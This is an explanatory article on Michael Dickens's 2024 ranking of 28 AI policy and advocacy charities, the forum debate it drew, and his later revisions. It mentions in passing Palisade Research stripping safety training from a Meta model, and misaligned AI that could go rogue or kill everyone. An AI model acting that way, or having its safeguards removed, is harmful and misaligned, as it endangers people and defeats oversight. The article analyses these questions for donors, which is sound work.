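# Michael Dickens's 2024 comparison of AI safety policy and advocacy charities

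## What did Dickens compare, and how did he do it?

In November 2024, Michael Dickens, a private donor and blogger, published *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a comparison of 28 organizations that work on government policy for artificial intelligence or closely related issues. He wrote it to decide where to donate his own money, and posted it on his website and the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) community. According to the forum's *Community* page, that community is partly a professional network of people looking for high-impact careers and partly a social community of people who want to do the most good possible.

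Dickens's top five were, in order, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He planned to donate $40,000, most of it to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and lobbies for a halt to advanced AI development.

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Dickens thinks AI is the largest such risk, and he distinguishes several kinds of work to reduce it. Technical alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Policy research means working out which AI laws or rules would be good, and policy advocacy means persuading officials or the public to support them. The rule he most wants is a government-enforced pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. He favors advocacy because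 he doubts alignment research will succeed in time, and because SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, won wide support before the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

Dickens gives many of his claims a credence, meaning his probability that the claim is true. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the comments, he gave an off-the-cuff figure of 30% for extinction. He also cares about neglectedness, or how little money or effort a cause receives, since an extra dollar tends to do more for a neglected cause. An organization is funding-constrained if it could do more useful work with more money. He repeatedly mentions Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds work on existential risk, including several of the organizations he reviewed.

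### Why he did not follow a grantmaker

Dickens claims no expertise in AI. He studied computer science at university and took three AI classes, with grades he calls "below average but not terrible". He has, however, long explained his donations in public. In *My Cause Selection*, Dickens (2015) compared causes from malaria prevention to AI safety and chose Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raised money for other charities. He spent about 100 hours on that document, with staff at several of the organizations answering his questions and friends reviewing his drafts. He also wrote that he trusted Open Philanthropy to recommend well-supported work on global catastrophes. In 2024 he worked faster, contacted few of the organizations, and counted Open Philanthropy's funding against a group.

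Dickens would still have preferred to leave the decision to an expert, but he found no grantmaker that suited him, mostly because they funded technical research. The Long-Term Future Fund had given very little to AI policy, and its spinoff, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, had not yet made a grant. SFF and Longview Philanthropy had made some AI policy grants but gave mostly to other things. Manifund, a fundraising platform, lets a few chosen people direct grants, but three of the six were current or former employees of AI companies, which made him disinclined to trust them.

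That left Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and the only grantmaker he found with up-to-date recommendations on AI policy. He discovered it after doing much of his own research, and three of its seven recommendations were his three least favorite organizations. These were the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in the US government and in think tanks. Of the other four, he reviewed only the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and was lukewarm about it. The 28 organizations he reviewed do not include the Institute for Law and AI, the Effective Institutions Project or FAR AI.

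Dickens and Founders Pledge agree on much about the danger. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, from Founders Pledge, describes companies racing to build risky systems without appropriate caution and governments vulnerable to capture by those companies, which is similar to Dickens's view. They disagree about how to tell whether an organization is helping, and the three rejected groups illustrate this disagreement in different ways.

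Founders Pledge and Dickens used different evidence to assess Horizon. For its review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge interviewed current and former fellows and other people in US policy. It reported more than 50 placements and found that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. Dickens instead read the six accomplishments on Horizon's own list of highlights that looked relevant to AI. He judged three perhaps marginally useful against x-risk, one irrelevant and two likely harmful, one of them an article on why people shouldn't worry about x-risk. The placement and retention figures show that the program gets people into government, but not what they do about extinction risk once there. Six writings from a pool of more than 50 fellows are thin evidence of that too, but they are at least relevant to it.

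Founders Pledge and Dickens both cited CSET's work with the US Department of Defense but drew opposite conclusions from it. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives one public case study of influence, in which CSET researchers took part in workshops while the Department was drafting principles for its use of AI. (CSET supplied a second case study that Founders Pledge could not share.) Dickens considered collaboration with the Department the most legible result he could find, and he guessed that it did net harm. The recommendation was also old, still describing a center that opened in 2019 as new. It openly relied on Open Philanthropy's research and endorsement, so following it would have meant indirectly following Open Philanthropy, which Dickens was trying to avoid.

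Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* bases its case for the British think tank on access, citing Britain's influence over emerging technology and evidence the think tank's staff gave to a parliamentary committee. Dickens skimmed a few of the think tank's reports, commented on two in detail and found one "mostly vacuous". He suspected that Founders Pledge gave too much weight to reputation and to building influence now for later use, but he said he didn't know exactly why their assessments differed.

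### The review

Dickens listed every organization he could find that worked on AI policy and spent one to two hours on each, but stopped researching an organization as soon as he found a reason not to donate to it. His post has 29 entries, but one, the Campaign for AI Safety, had already merged into another organization on the list.

Dickens used "every organization" loosely. He included Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and Manifund, but left out the research groups AI Impacts and Epoch AI. He conceded that he would sooner donate to AI Impacts than to METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and that he covered METR mainly because he had already thought about it.

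The stopping rule makes the entries hard to compare. Dickens wrote two sentences about the Future of Life Institute, which had organized a well-known open letter for a six-month pause. He said it had done some good advocacy but didn't need his money because it had a $400 million endowment. That is a good reason for a donor to consider other charities, but it means readers can learn little about the quality of an organization's work from a short entry.

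Dickens relied mainly on public websites, reports, fundraising pitches and podcast interviews. The head of the AI Safety and Governance Fund also shared plans with him privately, and Dickens asked the AI Policy Institute about its finances but got no answer. For most groups, he had to judge private work by public work. He reasoned that if a think tank's published reports were poor, its conversations with officials were probably no better.

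Much depends on that inference, and several commenters on the post disputed it. Zach Stein-Perlman had the impression that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did most of its good through private policy work and that its unimpressive publications might not matter. Camille argued that officials communicate in guarded language, so a group skilled at dealing with them will look vacuous from outside. Dickens replied that an organization with weak public output gives donors no reason to trust its hidden output. This seems a sound rule for a small donor, who cannot see the private work. But judging organizations by their public output is biased against any group whose main product is confidential advice, and Dickens had no way to measure the bias.

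Dickens disclosed that he had friends at METR and Palisade, and that he found out about his friend at METR only after writing its entry. He also knew people at CSET, Lightcone, PauseAI and the forecasting group Sentinel. He wrote that he might have ranked Palisade third instead of fourth if he hadn't been trying to resist bias toward his friends. His existing preference for PauseAI may matter more than these friendships. He had already called public advocacy probably the best marginal way to prevent extinction, and PauseAI "the only game in town" for it, in a Manifund comment from around the time of his first gifts to PauseAI.

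Two months after the post, Dickens (2025) explained in *Thoughts on My Donation Process* that he usually defers to people who know more, but had deliberately done so less this time. He argued that deference might give one donor the best chance of a correct decision, but that it reduces the total amount of reasoning in the group. He was 99% confident that the big funders had private information about the organizations he disliked, and about 75% confident that seeing it wouldn't materially change his mind. He expected the information to favor those organizations a little, so he had already rated them slightly higher.

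The argument works only if readers treat Dickens as one more independent voice rather than defer to him. At least one reader, Stein-Perlman, responded as Dickens hoped. Stein-Perlman commented that the ranking correlated negatively with his own beliefs, which he had largely taken from others, and that the post would push him to form more of his own view or raise its points with the people he deferred to.

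### Should he have sent out drafts?

Dickens did not show the organizations their entries before publishing. A commenter, Abby Babby, objected that when "a ton of people are reading" a report, its writer has some responsibility to let the organizations check the facts. Abby Babby added that much policy work is confidential, and that Dickens could also have checked his criticisms with someone who had worked for the US government.

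Another commenter, Jason, defended Dickens, arguing that a donor may reasonably decide using public data and share the result, and that Dickens had been open about his limits. In Jason's view, organizations that keep their work private have accepted that small donors can't take it into account. He thought these organizations had presumably considered what to tell donors, so asking them would probably reveal little, and having to write to some 28 organizations would discourage people from doing such reviews.

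Larks, who had published reviews of AI safety organizations for years, called the point about inquiries "quite false". Larks said that small organizations aren't that strategic about what they disclose and will often explain by email what they never got around to publishing, even basic information such as the year's publications. Larks also disagreed that the work was prohibitive, having managed it by keeping a spreadsheet, generating emails from a template and giving each organization a few days to comment on its section.

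Dickens said one big advantage of sending drafts to organizations was that they could correct misconceptions. But doing so would have taken time and might have delayed the post until after he had made his 2024 donations, and he feared that talking to people would make him too polite to write harsh but true things. Larks accepted the concern about politeness. Dickens also said organizations could still reply after publication. Abby Babby answered that people who read the first version are unlikely to return for the corrected one, and that some groups will explain in confidence what they would never post in a public thread.

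Comments on the comparison revealed two factual errors, which allow a rough test of Dickens's method. The first concerned MIRI, which had moved from technical research to advocacy in 2024. Dickens had written that MIRI planned to target a general audience rather than policymakers, and gave this as a reason for ranking it fifth. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, replied within an hour and a half of publication. He said that MIRI had a new technical governance team whose work was mostly aimed at policymakers and people doing related work, and that he had just spent a week in Washington, his third such trip that year, mostly meeting policymakers. Dickens added a correction the next day and raised his opinion of MIRI, but left it in fifth place.

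Larks was right on this point. Bourgon was happy to describe the work in public and said only that it had been "less visible to date", so a single email would have caught the mistake. Jason assumed that organizations have already published what they want donors to know, which was wrong in this case.

The second error was about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dickens had described as doing mainly alignment research. When a reader questioned this, he looked again and agreed that the publications looked more like policy research, but couldn't say why he had thought otherwise. He thought his earlier judgment was probably wrong, but left the question open because he had spent more time on it originally and the answer wouldn't affect his donations. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, told him that GovAI does far more policy work than technical work. GovAI's annual report for 2025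 fits that description, covering governance research, expert input to governments and companies, and training programs. Dickens left the original sentence in the post without a correction.

Sending a draft would probably have fixed this too, but so would checking GovAI's list of publications more carefully. The mistake happened because the review was rushed. It also shows a weakness of relying on replies after publication, since other readers raised the problem and Dickens had little reason to pursue it once he knew it didn't affect his own decision.

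Neither error changed where his money went, which supports his view that the shortcut was acceptable for his own purposes. Readers who used the post as a guide to the field were less protected from such errors. The commenters who clarified their own organizations' work came from MIRI, the AI Safety and Governance Fund and Sentinel, all groups he liked. As Abby Babby had predicted, nobody replied on behalf of the five he said he would not fund. His harshest entries were therefore checked the least, though the silence doesn't show that he got them wrong.

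### Reception

Readers mostly praised the way Dickens showed his work. Ariel Simnegar called the post "a model example of reasoning transparency", the community's term for explaining how one reached a conclusion and how sure one is of it. On 27 December 2024 Sarah Cheng, who mentions working on the Forum in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, curated the post, which means featuring it for other readers. Cheng cited its reasoning transparency and the discussion it had started, and had returned to it several times while planning end-of-year donations. Stein-Perlman thanked Dickens for writing the post but added that this was "absolutely not an endorsement of the post's conclusions". The two highest-scoring comments, by the blogger Scott Alexander and the alignment researcher Neel Nanda, were both criticisms.

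## Why did he favor policy advocacy over technical research?

For more than a decade before the post, Dickens had leaned toward longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, but he gave to animal-focused groups and global priorities research, which studies how to do the most good, rather than to work on existential risk. He disliked existential risk as a cause, partly because many of its supporters seemed to him to disregard animals. One commenter, Jeff Kaufman, replied that most people he knew in the field thought animal welfare quite important. Dickens came to support the cause because he noticed that he had been letting distaste override conclusions he already accepted, not because of a new argument.

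From x-risk he reached policy advocacy through a series of comparisons, most with a credence attached:

| Claim | Credence |
| --- | --- |
| At current funding levels, x-risk work does more good per dollar than work on animals' long-term future | 65% |
| X-risk is a higher priority than global priorities research | 70% |
| AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction | 85% |
| AI policy is more promising than technical research | 80% |
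| Slowing AI is better than advancing capabilities and safety together | 85% |
| Working against AI companies is better than working with them | 80% |
| Policy advocacy is more neglected than policy research | 90% |

Dickens narrowly favored reducing existential risk (x-risk) over helping animals. He was 90% confident that the welfare of animals alive today matters far more in total than that of humans, but he chose x-risk because he expected a friendly AI to be good for animals too. He decided against global priorities research because, regardless of funding, its problems looked too hard to solve before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people.

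Dickens saw real hope for technical research only if AGI proved much harder to build than it looks or alignment proved surprisingly easy. A donation can't make either more likely. He had once been even more pessimistic about policy, but support for SB 1047 and polls showing public concern about extinction changed his mind. The polls also made him trust his own judgment more, because people with better social skills had told him that talk of extinction would put the public off.

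Most of the argument depends on this step, which has little evidence to support it. Dickens admitted that he didn't know which alignment research was promising, and that some researchers think a solution is fairly near.

He also preferred advocacy to policy research, but admitted he didn't have much of an argument for this. He was 70% confident that going from no regulation to mediocre regulation would help more than going from mediocre to good. He was only 50% confident that a law to slow AI is easy to write, and in a footnote he mocked his own reasoning as "famous last words".

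### Why a pause, and why soon?

Dickens reasoned that lawmakers can't write rules that permit safe AI systems and forbid dangerous ones if nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. He therefore saw little to gain from careful drafting and thought waiting could be dangerous. He considered it unlikely that AI would transform society within five years, but Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, believed human-level AI could arrive in one or two. Dickens would accept economically stifling rules to avoid even one extra percentage point of extinction risk. People who wanted a more measured law could already work from SB 1047.

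The objection he took most seriously was that slowing down would let China, or a less careful company, pull ahead. He was 90% confident that this was wrong. The United States was already leading, China seemed to him less interested in a race, and treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had argued that a pause would let computing hardware pile up and cause a sudden leap in AI later. Dickens answered that a pause would also reduce demand for chips.

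He cut a long criticism of responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise safeguards as their models become more dangerous. After reading defenders of these policies, he concluded that many of them would also prefer a pause in AI development but thought it infeasible. The remaining disagreement was about how much harm a pause would do.

### The quantitative model

Dickens compared preventing extinction to voting. A vote changes the result only if it breaks a tie, and a donation to alignment research prevents extinction only if it pushes total spending above the cost of solving alignment. He guessed that solving it would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, not counting research he considered safety work in name only.

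His uncertainty about those figures spans several orders of magnitude, so the plausible costs overlap with the plausible spending. If he were nearly certain of the figures, a donation would be almost worthless. Nobody knows the actual cost, and *How hard a problem is alignment* treats the difficulty as an open question, using the Apollo program, at about $200 billion in current money, as one yardstick.

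With Dickens's default inputs, which he called made-up, a donation to policy was about three times as cost-effective as one to technical research. He reported that somewhat more pessimistic inputs could raise that ratio above 1,000. Technical research would be more cost-effective for someone who put the chance of solving alignment without government intervention close to 50%.

Dickens built the model after deciding to fund policy. He said that he would have changed the model if its results had contradicted his beliefs, and would have changed his beliefs only if he could find no reasonable way to make it fit them. The model can therefore show that his beliefs are consistent, but it adds little independent support for them.

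One of his examples is also puzzling because its median doesn't match the one he gave. By default, the cost of solving alignment follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The cost has a 25% chance of being under $1 billion and a 25% chance of being over $1 trillion. The median is the square root of those two figures multiplied together, or about $32 billion, which is about a third of the $100 billion Dickens gave as his median guess.

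Raising the lower quartile of the cost estimate to $10 billion moves the median to $100 billion and cuts the chance that the cost is under $1 billion to about 9%. Dickens reports that the value of research then drops to about zero, and he uses this case to show how the ratio can exceed 1,000.

A simple calculation gives a much smaller drop. A donation makes the difference only if the cost lies just above what everyone else will spend. If others spend exactly $1 billion, an extra $1 million has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of making the difference with the default inputs and about a 1 in 21,000 chance with the higher quartile, a fall of about a quarter. If others' spending is log-normal, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the fall is about three-quarters. If the value of policy stays the same, the ratio would rise from 3 to between 4 and 12.

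The post does not explain the drop to zero, so the figure of 1,000 deserves little weight. The same goes for any impression that small changes in the inputs make the case for policy overwhelming.

### With the companies or against them?

Dickens said he knew of no strong evidence on whether to work with AI companies or against them. His main argument for working against them was that effective rules will cost the companies money, so rules they like won't be effective. He thought safety advocates might lose a political fight with the companies, but that letting the companies choose the rules was certain to fail.

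He also listed cases, mostly from OpenAI, where working from the inside had failed. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment, but the leaders of its alignment team complained that they never got it, and the company later disbanded the team. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat. The board fired Altman, but he came back and the safety-minded members lost their seats. Dickens also cited a 1968 article on the Vietnam War by James C. Thomson, who argued that officials with doubts kept quiet to preserve their influence and then never used it.

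Scott Alexander replied that these examples were one-sided. His counterexamples were Abraham Lincoln, who ended slavery by gaining power in a government that had enforced it, and Jimmy Carter, who won Georgia's governorship with the votes of racists before turning against segregation. Alexander also questioned whether safety-minded founders had made things worse. He suggested that without them, the leading companies might be one to five years further behind but have no interest in alignment, and that safety advocates might have done little with the extra time.

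Alexander's larger worry was that activism would lose the AI companies' goodwill. He suspected that the outcome would depend on how much alignment work the companies do while AI is rapidly improving itself. He imagined OpenAI's executives deciding whether to assign 10% or 20% of their copies of GPT-6, a model that did not yet exist, to alignment. If they had come to see safety advocates as a hated political enemy, they might choose 10%, and a few more bills like SB 1047 might not make up for it. Alexander was undecided overall. He favored activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it loses, and preparation for a pause campaign later, when the danger is more obvious.

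Dickens conceded the point about one-sided examples and said Alexander had moved him "toward greater uncertainty", though he didn't give an updated probability. He resisted the rest of Alexander's argument, which he thought required alignment to be fairly easy, AI progress to be gradual and company leaders to be open to persuasion. Alexander accepted that he was assuming gradual progress. He thought the assumption about persuasion was the least doubtful of the three, since the companies already had alignment teams and presumably held meetings about their budgets.

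Others in the field were also divided. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named many mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included supporting the leading AI companies and advocating an unhelpful pause.

Staffing figures give Alexander's argument mixed support. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one. That left plenty of room for goodwill to make a difference, but years of friendly relations had not yet produced a large commitment. Staff numbers also don't show how a company would divide its computing power in a crisis.

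Events in 2026 weakened Dickens's claim that companies will accept only useless rules. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training runs, which would be real constraints on his own company, Anthropic.

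But Amodei still opposes a general pause. His plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which is far from a halt that lasts until someone can show the technology is safe. It is unclear what moved the leaders. Alexander could credit good relations with safety advocates, and Dickens could credit outside pressure or fear of what the companies were building. But the employees' letter fits Alexander's view better, because Dickens's examples suggested that insiders rarely use their influence.

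### Is delay worth the cost?

Dickens wrote that he should switch sides if he was wrong about one argument, that delaying AI means giving up too many of its benefits. He answered that delay harms only people alive now, while extinction harms every later generation. He also calculated that, even for people who hope to settle space, a century's delay would mean losing only about 0.00003% of the reachable universe if it stays usable for a billion years.

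Matthew Barnett questioned whether misaligned AI would leave the future empty of value. If the AIs that replaced humanity were conscious and lived well, and digital minds count as much as biological ones, the far future would be good whether or not AI was aligned. Misaligned AI might kill people alive today, but they might also die of old age if delaying AI held back medical advances for decades. Barnett argued that, on those assumptions, a utilitarian has no strong reason to prefer delay.

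Dickens called this argument better than any other he had considered in that part of the post, but he didn't accept it. He said animals evolved happiness because it was useful to them, and since AIs did not evolve, they would probably lack it by default. He added that an AI that killed everyone to achieve some goal would be pursuing that goal, not its own happiness. Barnett thought AIs were more likely to have a mixture of goals, as people do, with some tied to their own mental states. He pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, resembles the way animals learn.

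Dickens said he hadn't examined his own position much because it was standard among AI safety advocates. His argument may not need the whole position. If a future run by misaligned AI were worth even 1% less on average than one with aligned AI, that loss over the whole long-term future would outweigh a few decades of delay, provided the delay reduced the risk. Barnett's argument works only if the two futures are almost equally good or the one run by misaligned AI is better. Barnett allowed that it might be better, since digital minds might be far more numerous or happier than people.

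### How likely is extinction?

Vasco Grilo asked Dickens how likely extinction was in the next ten years, and how low the figure would have to be for him to fund animal welfare instead. Dickens gave no threshold. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, and he added that it was roughly 75% if humanity "doesn't get its act together". He also gave a rough 20% chance that superintelligent AI, which would far outperform people, would arrive within ten years. Grilo multiplied 30% by 20% to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade, and argued that this was much too high.

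Grilo based his argument on deaths in war, which roughly follow a power law. In the version he used, a war that kills ten times as many people is only about 2.5% as likely. If AI catastrophes followed the same pattern, a 6% chance of everyone dying would imply a 239% chance of at least a tenth of humanity dying, which is impossible. Grilo put the chance of extinction within ten years below one in a million.

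Dickens replied that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone or no one, so the power law didn't apply. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about 10% of people at roughly one in a thousand. He also argued that even someone 99% confident in Grilo's model should get most of their estimate from the remaining 1%. Giving Dickens's figure of 6% a weight of 1% makes the total at least 0.06%, which is 600 times Grilo's upper limit. Grilo countered that a power law probably overstates extinction risk, since no catastrophe can kill more people than exist.

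The 239% figure is impossible, so Dickens's estimate and the pattern of war deaths can't both be right for AI, but either could be wrong. Wars are a poor guide to a technology that could act on its own, but Dickens offered no evidence for his all-or-nothing view. The exchange matters to his donations because he was only 65% confident in choosing x-risk over animals, and that choice would be much harder to defend if the risk were 0.06% instead of 6%.

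### What did he change in 2025?

On 19 September 2025, Dickens published *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* on his blog, Philosophical Multicore. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had commissioned the report to find neglected work in AI safety. He spent three months on it and identified 77 organizations.

In the report, Dickens again favored advocacy, but he relied more on its neglectedness than on the claim that alignment research will fail. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, included a quick estimate that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cited Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Another reason was that research takes years to produce agreement, and powerful AI may arrive first.

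These findings support his 2024 view less than they may appear to. Dickens chose to focus on advocacy and animals before listing projects, and he doubted that he would have recommended any alignment research even if he had investigated it. He also had not seriously tried to measure how much work goes into research and how much into policy. He acknowledged the worry that US rules would let Chinese developers take the lead but did not discuss it further.

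He was open about the risk that advocacy could backfire. Some people he respected thought it backfired by default, and he didn't understand why, so he acknowledged that he might be missing something. He believed that past warnings about AI had sometimes encouraged people to build it, and concluded that advocates should stress its dangers rather than its importance. His top project ideas were talking to policymakers about existential risk, writing legislation, making AI training more animal-friendly, and planning for animal welfare after AI transforms society.

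Two months later, Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, put his P(doom) at around 50%, up from the 30% he had given for extinction. He didn't explain the increase, and the earlier figure was off the cuff, so the change may not mean much. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, put the risk on the present path at no less than 25%. By late 2025 he was more confident in a pause, mainly because it would also give people time to address dangers other than misalignment, such as misuse. He still called it a bad plan that was unlikely to work, but less bad than the others.

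Dickens's larger revision concerned animals, which he had mostly set aside in 2024 because he thought a friendly AI would probably treat them well. He now reasoned that even an 80% chance of that leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome, while work on the problem receives much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety does. This comparison is a little too simple, because an aligned AI can be bad for animals only if someone first solves alignment. If P(doom) is 50%, the chance of an aligned AI that is bad for animals is at most 10%, a fifth of the risk of doom. But he put animal-related work at under 5% of AI safety resources in the executive summary of his September report, so his argument from neglectedness still holds.

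*I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives another reason for doubt. Current alignment methods resemble giving an AI a list of virtues, and nobody knows how such an AI would weigh animals' interest in not being tortured against people's wish to eat meat.

Dickens kept donating to reduce existential risk. He thought the advocacy he liked best might be even more neglected than work on animals, and that a pause in AI development would give people more time for both.

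## How did the 28 organizations rank, and what decided their places?

Dickens ranked his top five organizations and sorted the other 23 into five tiers, which he said he hadn't thought about very hard.

| Tier | Organizations |
| --- | --- |
| Top candidates, in order | AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research, MIRI |
| Good, but not short of money | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety |
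| Would fund with more money | ControlAI, Existential Risk Observatory, Lightcone Infrastructure, PauseAI Global, Sentinel |
| Would fund with a lot more money, perhaps after groups in other causes | AI Policy Institute, Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), Center for Human-Compatible AI, Manifund |
| Might fund with a lot more money | METR, GovAI, CivAI, AI Standards Lab, Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Policy |
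| Would not fund | Horizon Institute for Public Service, CSET, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Stop AI, The Future Society |

The tiers show where Dickens would donate an extra dollar, so a group could do excellent work and still miss the top five. The Center for AI Safety wrote the first version of SB 1047 and published a statement on AI risk signed by major figures in the field. But it had already received $9 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1 million from SFF. Dickens was also less enthusiastic about its other projects, such as a textbook and computing power for safety researchers.

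### The top five

Dickens wanted a group that works to persuade policymakers, prioritizes existential risk over lesser AI problems, focuses on US policy and is funding-constrained. He judged that only PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and Palisade met all four criteria, and they came second, third and fourth.

Dickens ranked the AI Safety and Governance Fund first. To his knowledge, Mikhail Samin ran it alone. Samin planned to buy ads to test which explanations of AI risk people find persuasive. Dickens put the fund first because the tests would cost little and the results could improve everyone's later campaigns. He also thought Samin had a good track record, but expected the fund to drop down his list quickly if it got more money.

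PauseAI US came second because protests receive so little funding. If the two approaches were equally funded, Dickens would have expected more from groups that talk to policymakers than from protests, though he was only 60% confident.

Dickens was nearly indifferent between the Center for AI Policy and Palisade, which builds demonstrations of AI systems' offensive capabilities to show policymakers the risks. Palisade had, for example, removed the safety training from a Meta language model. Dickens thought the demonstrations were as likely to waste effort as to help, partly because nobody can demonstrate an ability to cause extinction until it is too late. But Palisade was hiring for policy work, and he expected new donations to fund that work. He gave the Center for AI Policy a slight edge because its staff had more political experience and its blunter message would put off large funders.

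MIRI's place depended mostly on Dickens's trust in its leaders. He had a high opinion of them and was sure they wouldn't compromise on extinction risk. But MIRI had over 100 times as much money as PauseAI, and its new strategy had produced few results. Dickens also wasn't convinced that its planned website, book and online reference were good ideas. Samin was more enthusiastic and said MIRI should be the default choice for donors.

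MIRI had started fundraising again, and after its head told Dickens about its meetings in Washington, it arguably met all four criteria too. Dickens kept it fifth because those meetings were only part of its work. The criteria therefore describe the kind of group he was looking for, but cost, neglectedness and trust affected the order more.

### Why other groups fell short

Location counted against several groups. Existential Risk Observatory had helped make the case for a pause in *Time* magazine, but it was based in the Netherlands, and Dickens thought Dutch policy would matter little. ControlAI was campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, and its plan for reaching a point where people could solve alignment was the most concrete he had seen. But it did not focus on the United States, and he couldn't tell how much credit it deserved for the success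 of its earlier campaigns. He barely looked at the Centre for Long-Term Policy, which works in Norway, because he thought nobody would build superintelligence there. The Simon Institute works on United Nations policy, and most of its work seemed to him reasonable but only distantly related to extinction.

Other groups worked on problems Dickens considered too small. He found the word "extinction" only once in all of The Future Society's materials. AI Standards Lab wrote standards that rarely concerned existential risk, and CivAI's latest demonstration was about fake images. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did better than most research groups because its proposals were specific, such as asking Britain to spend £50 million on prizes and similar incentives. But almost all its work was on risks short of extinction, and he preferred advocacy to research.

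METR's tests could lead a company to stop developing a dangerous model, but only if the company gave METR access and acted on the results. Dickens expected companies to interpret any ambiguity in their own favor. The tests might also give regulators a template, but he wanted a pause that didn't depend on test results.

Dickens doubted that more money would achieve much at some groups. The AI Policy Institute ran useful polls, including one in which 56% of voters favored significantly slower AI progress and 27% disagreed, but he thought each further poll would add less. As far as he knew, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's advocacy consisted of the computer scientist Stuart Russell using his influence, which didn't require donations. CEEALAR runs a hotel for people working on AI safety and other causes, and Dickens saw no strong case that it multiplied their impact. He admired Manifund for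 getting unusually informative fundraising pitches from charities, though it did no policy work.

Sentinel, a small team of forecasters, watches world events for early signs of catastrophe. It was tentatively Dickens's first choice for reducing nuclear and biological risks, but he didn't know who was reading its reports. Nuño Sempere replied for Sentinel that informing readers was only part of its purpose, since it also had an emergency team that could act.

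Dickens used invented numbers to explain why he passed over Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one unit of value on average, and Lightcone makes each of them 20% better. A donation to Lightcone is then worth two units. If well-chosen policy work is worth five, a donor who can identify it should fund it directly. The result depends entirely on the numbers chosen. If Lightcone improved each kind of work by 50%, a donation to it would also be worth five units. The same reasoning explains why Dickens liked Lightcone more for donors who don't know which work is best. He had given it $200, mainly as a reward for its pitch on Manifund.

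### A model law and two reports

Dickens's reviews of the Center for AI Policy and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience show what he looked for in a policy group. The Center for AI Policy had published a model law that would require anyone buying a $30,000 AI chip to fill out a one-page registration form. The most advanced AI systems would need permits based on the quality of their safety testing. The law would also give the government emergency powers to shut down a system that was going rogue.

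Dickens called this "a breath of fresh air". He joked that most proposals he had read amounted to "make the regulation be good instead of bad".

Dickens commented on two reports from the British think tank and was 75% confident that they weren't good. He preferred the one on how AI companies govern risk, which he thought identified real weaknesses and proposed changes that would help a little. But it relied on companies to comply voluntarily. The specialist risk advisers it proposed would challenge a company's plans but not make the final decisions, whereas Dickens wanted them to have a veto. He also thought that "best practice" in risk management, which almost by definition means what other industries already do, was far too weak for a technology that could kill everyone. The report didn't explain how to carry out many of its recommendations, such as building consensus about holistic risk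 management.

The other report, which Dickens called mostly vacuous, responded to the British government's plans for "pro-innovation" AI regulation. Its four main proposals were to make regulation more coherent and efficient, give regulators enough expertise, find and fill gaps in the rules, and adapt as AI advances. Dickens objected that nobody favors inefficient or ignorant regulators. He liked a suggestion that one body should regulate all AI, but the report also said that a single body might not be necessary. The report gave no argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, so he didn't see how it could change a reader's mind.

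The comparison is a little unfair, because an advocacy group writes a model law to state its demands, while a think tank answering a government consultation may want to be invited back. But Dickens objects to the substance of the risk advisers' work, not its tone. Leaving the final decision with the company gives the public little protection if that company is reckless. A clear proposal may still fail, and Congress did not pass the model law during the group's two years of work.

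### Does weak public work mean weak private work?

Dickens assumed that a group with poor reports probably also did poor work in private, but Zach Stein-Perlman thought that The Future Society, like the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, probably did its best work in private. Camille said that officials speak guardedly because they give public reasons that suit their role, and that experienced listeners pick up the hints. Abby Babby added that some information is dangerous to publish, even in reply to criticism.

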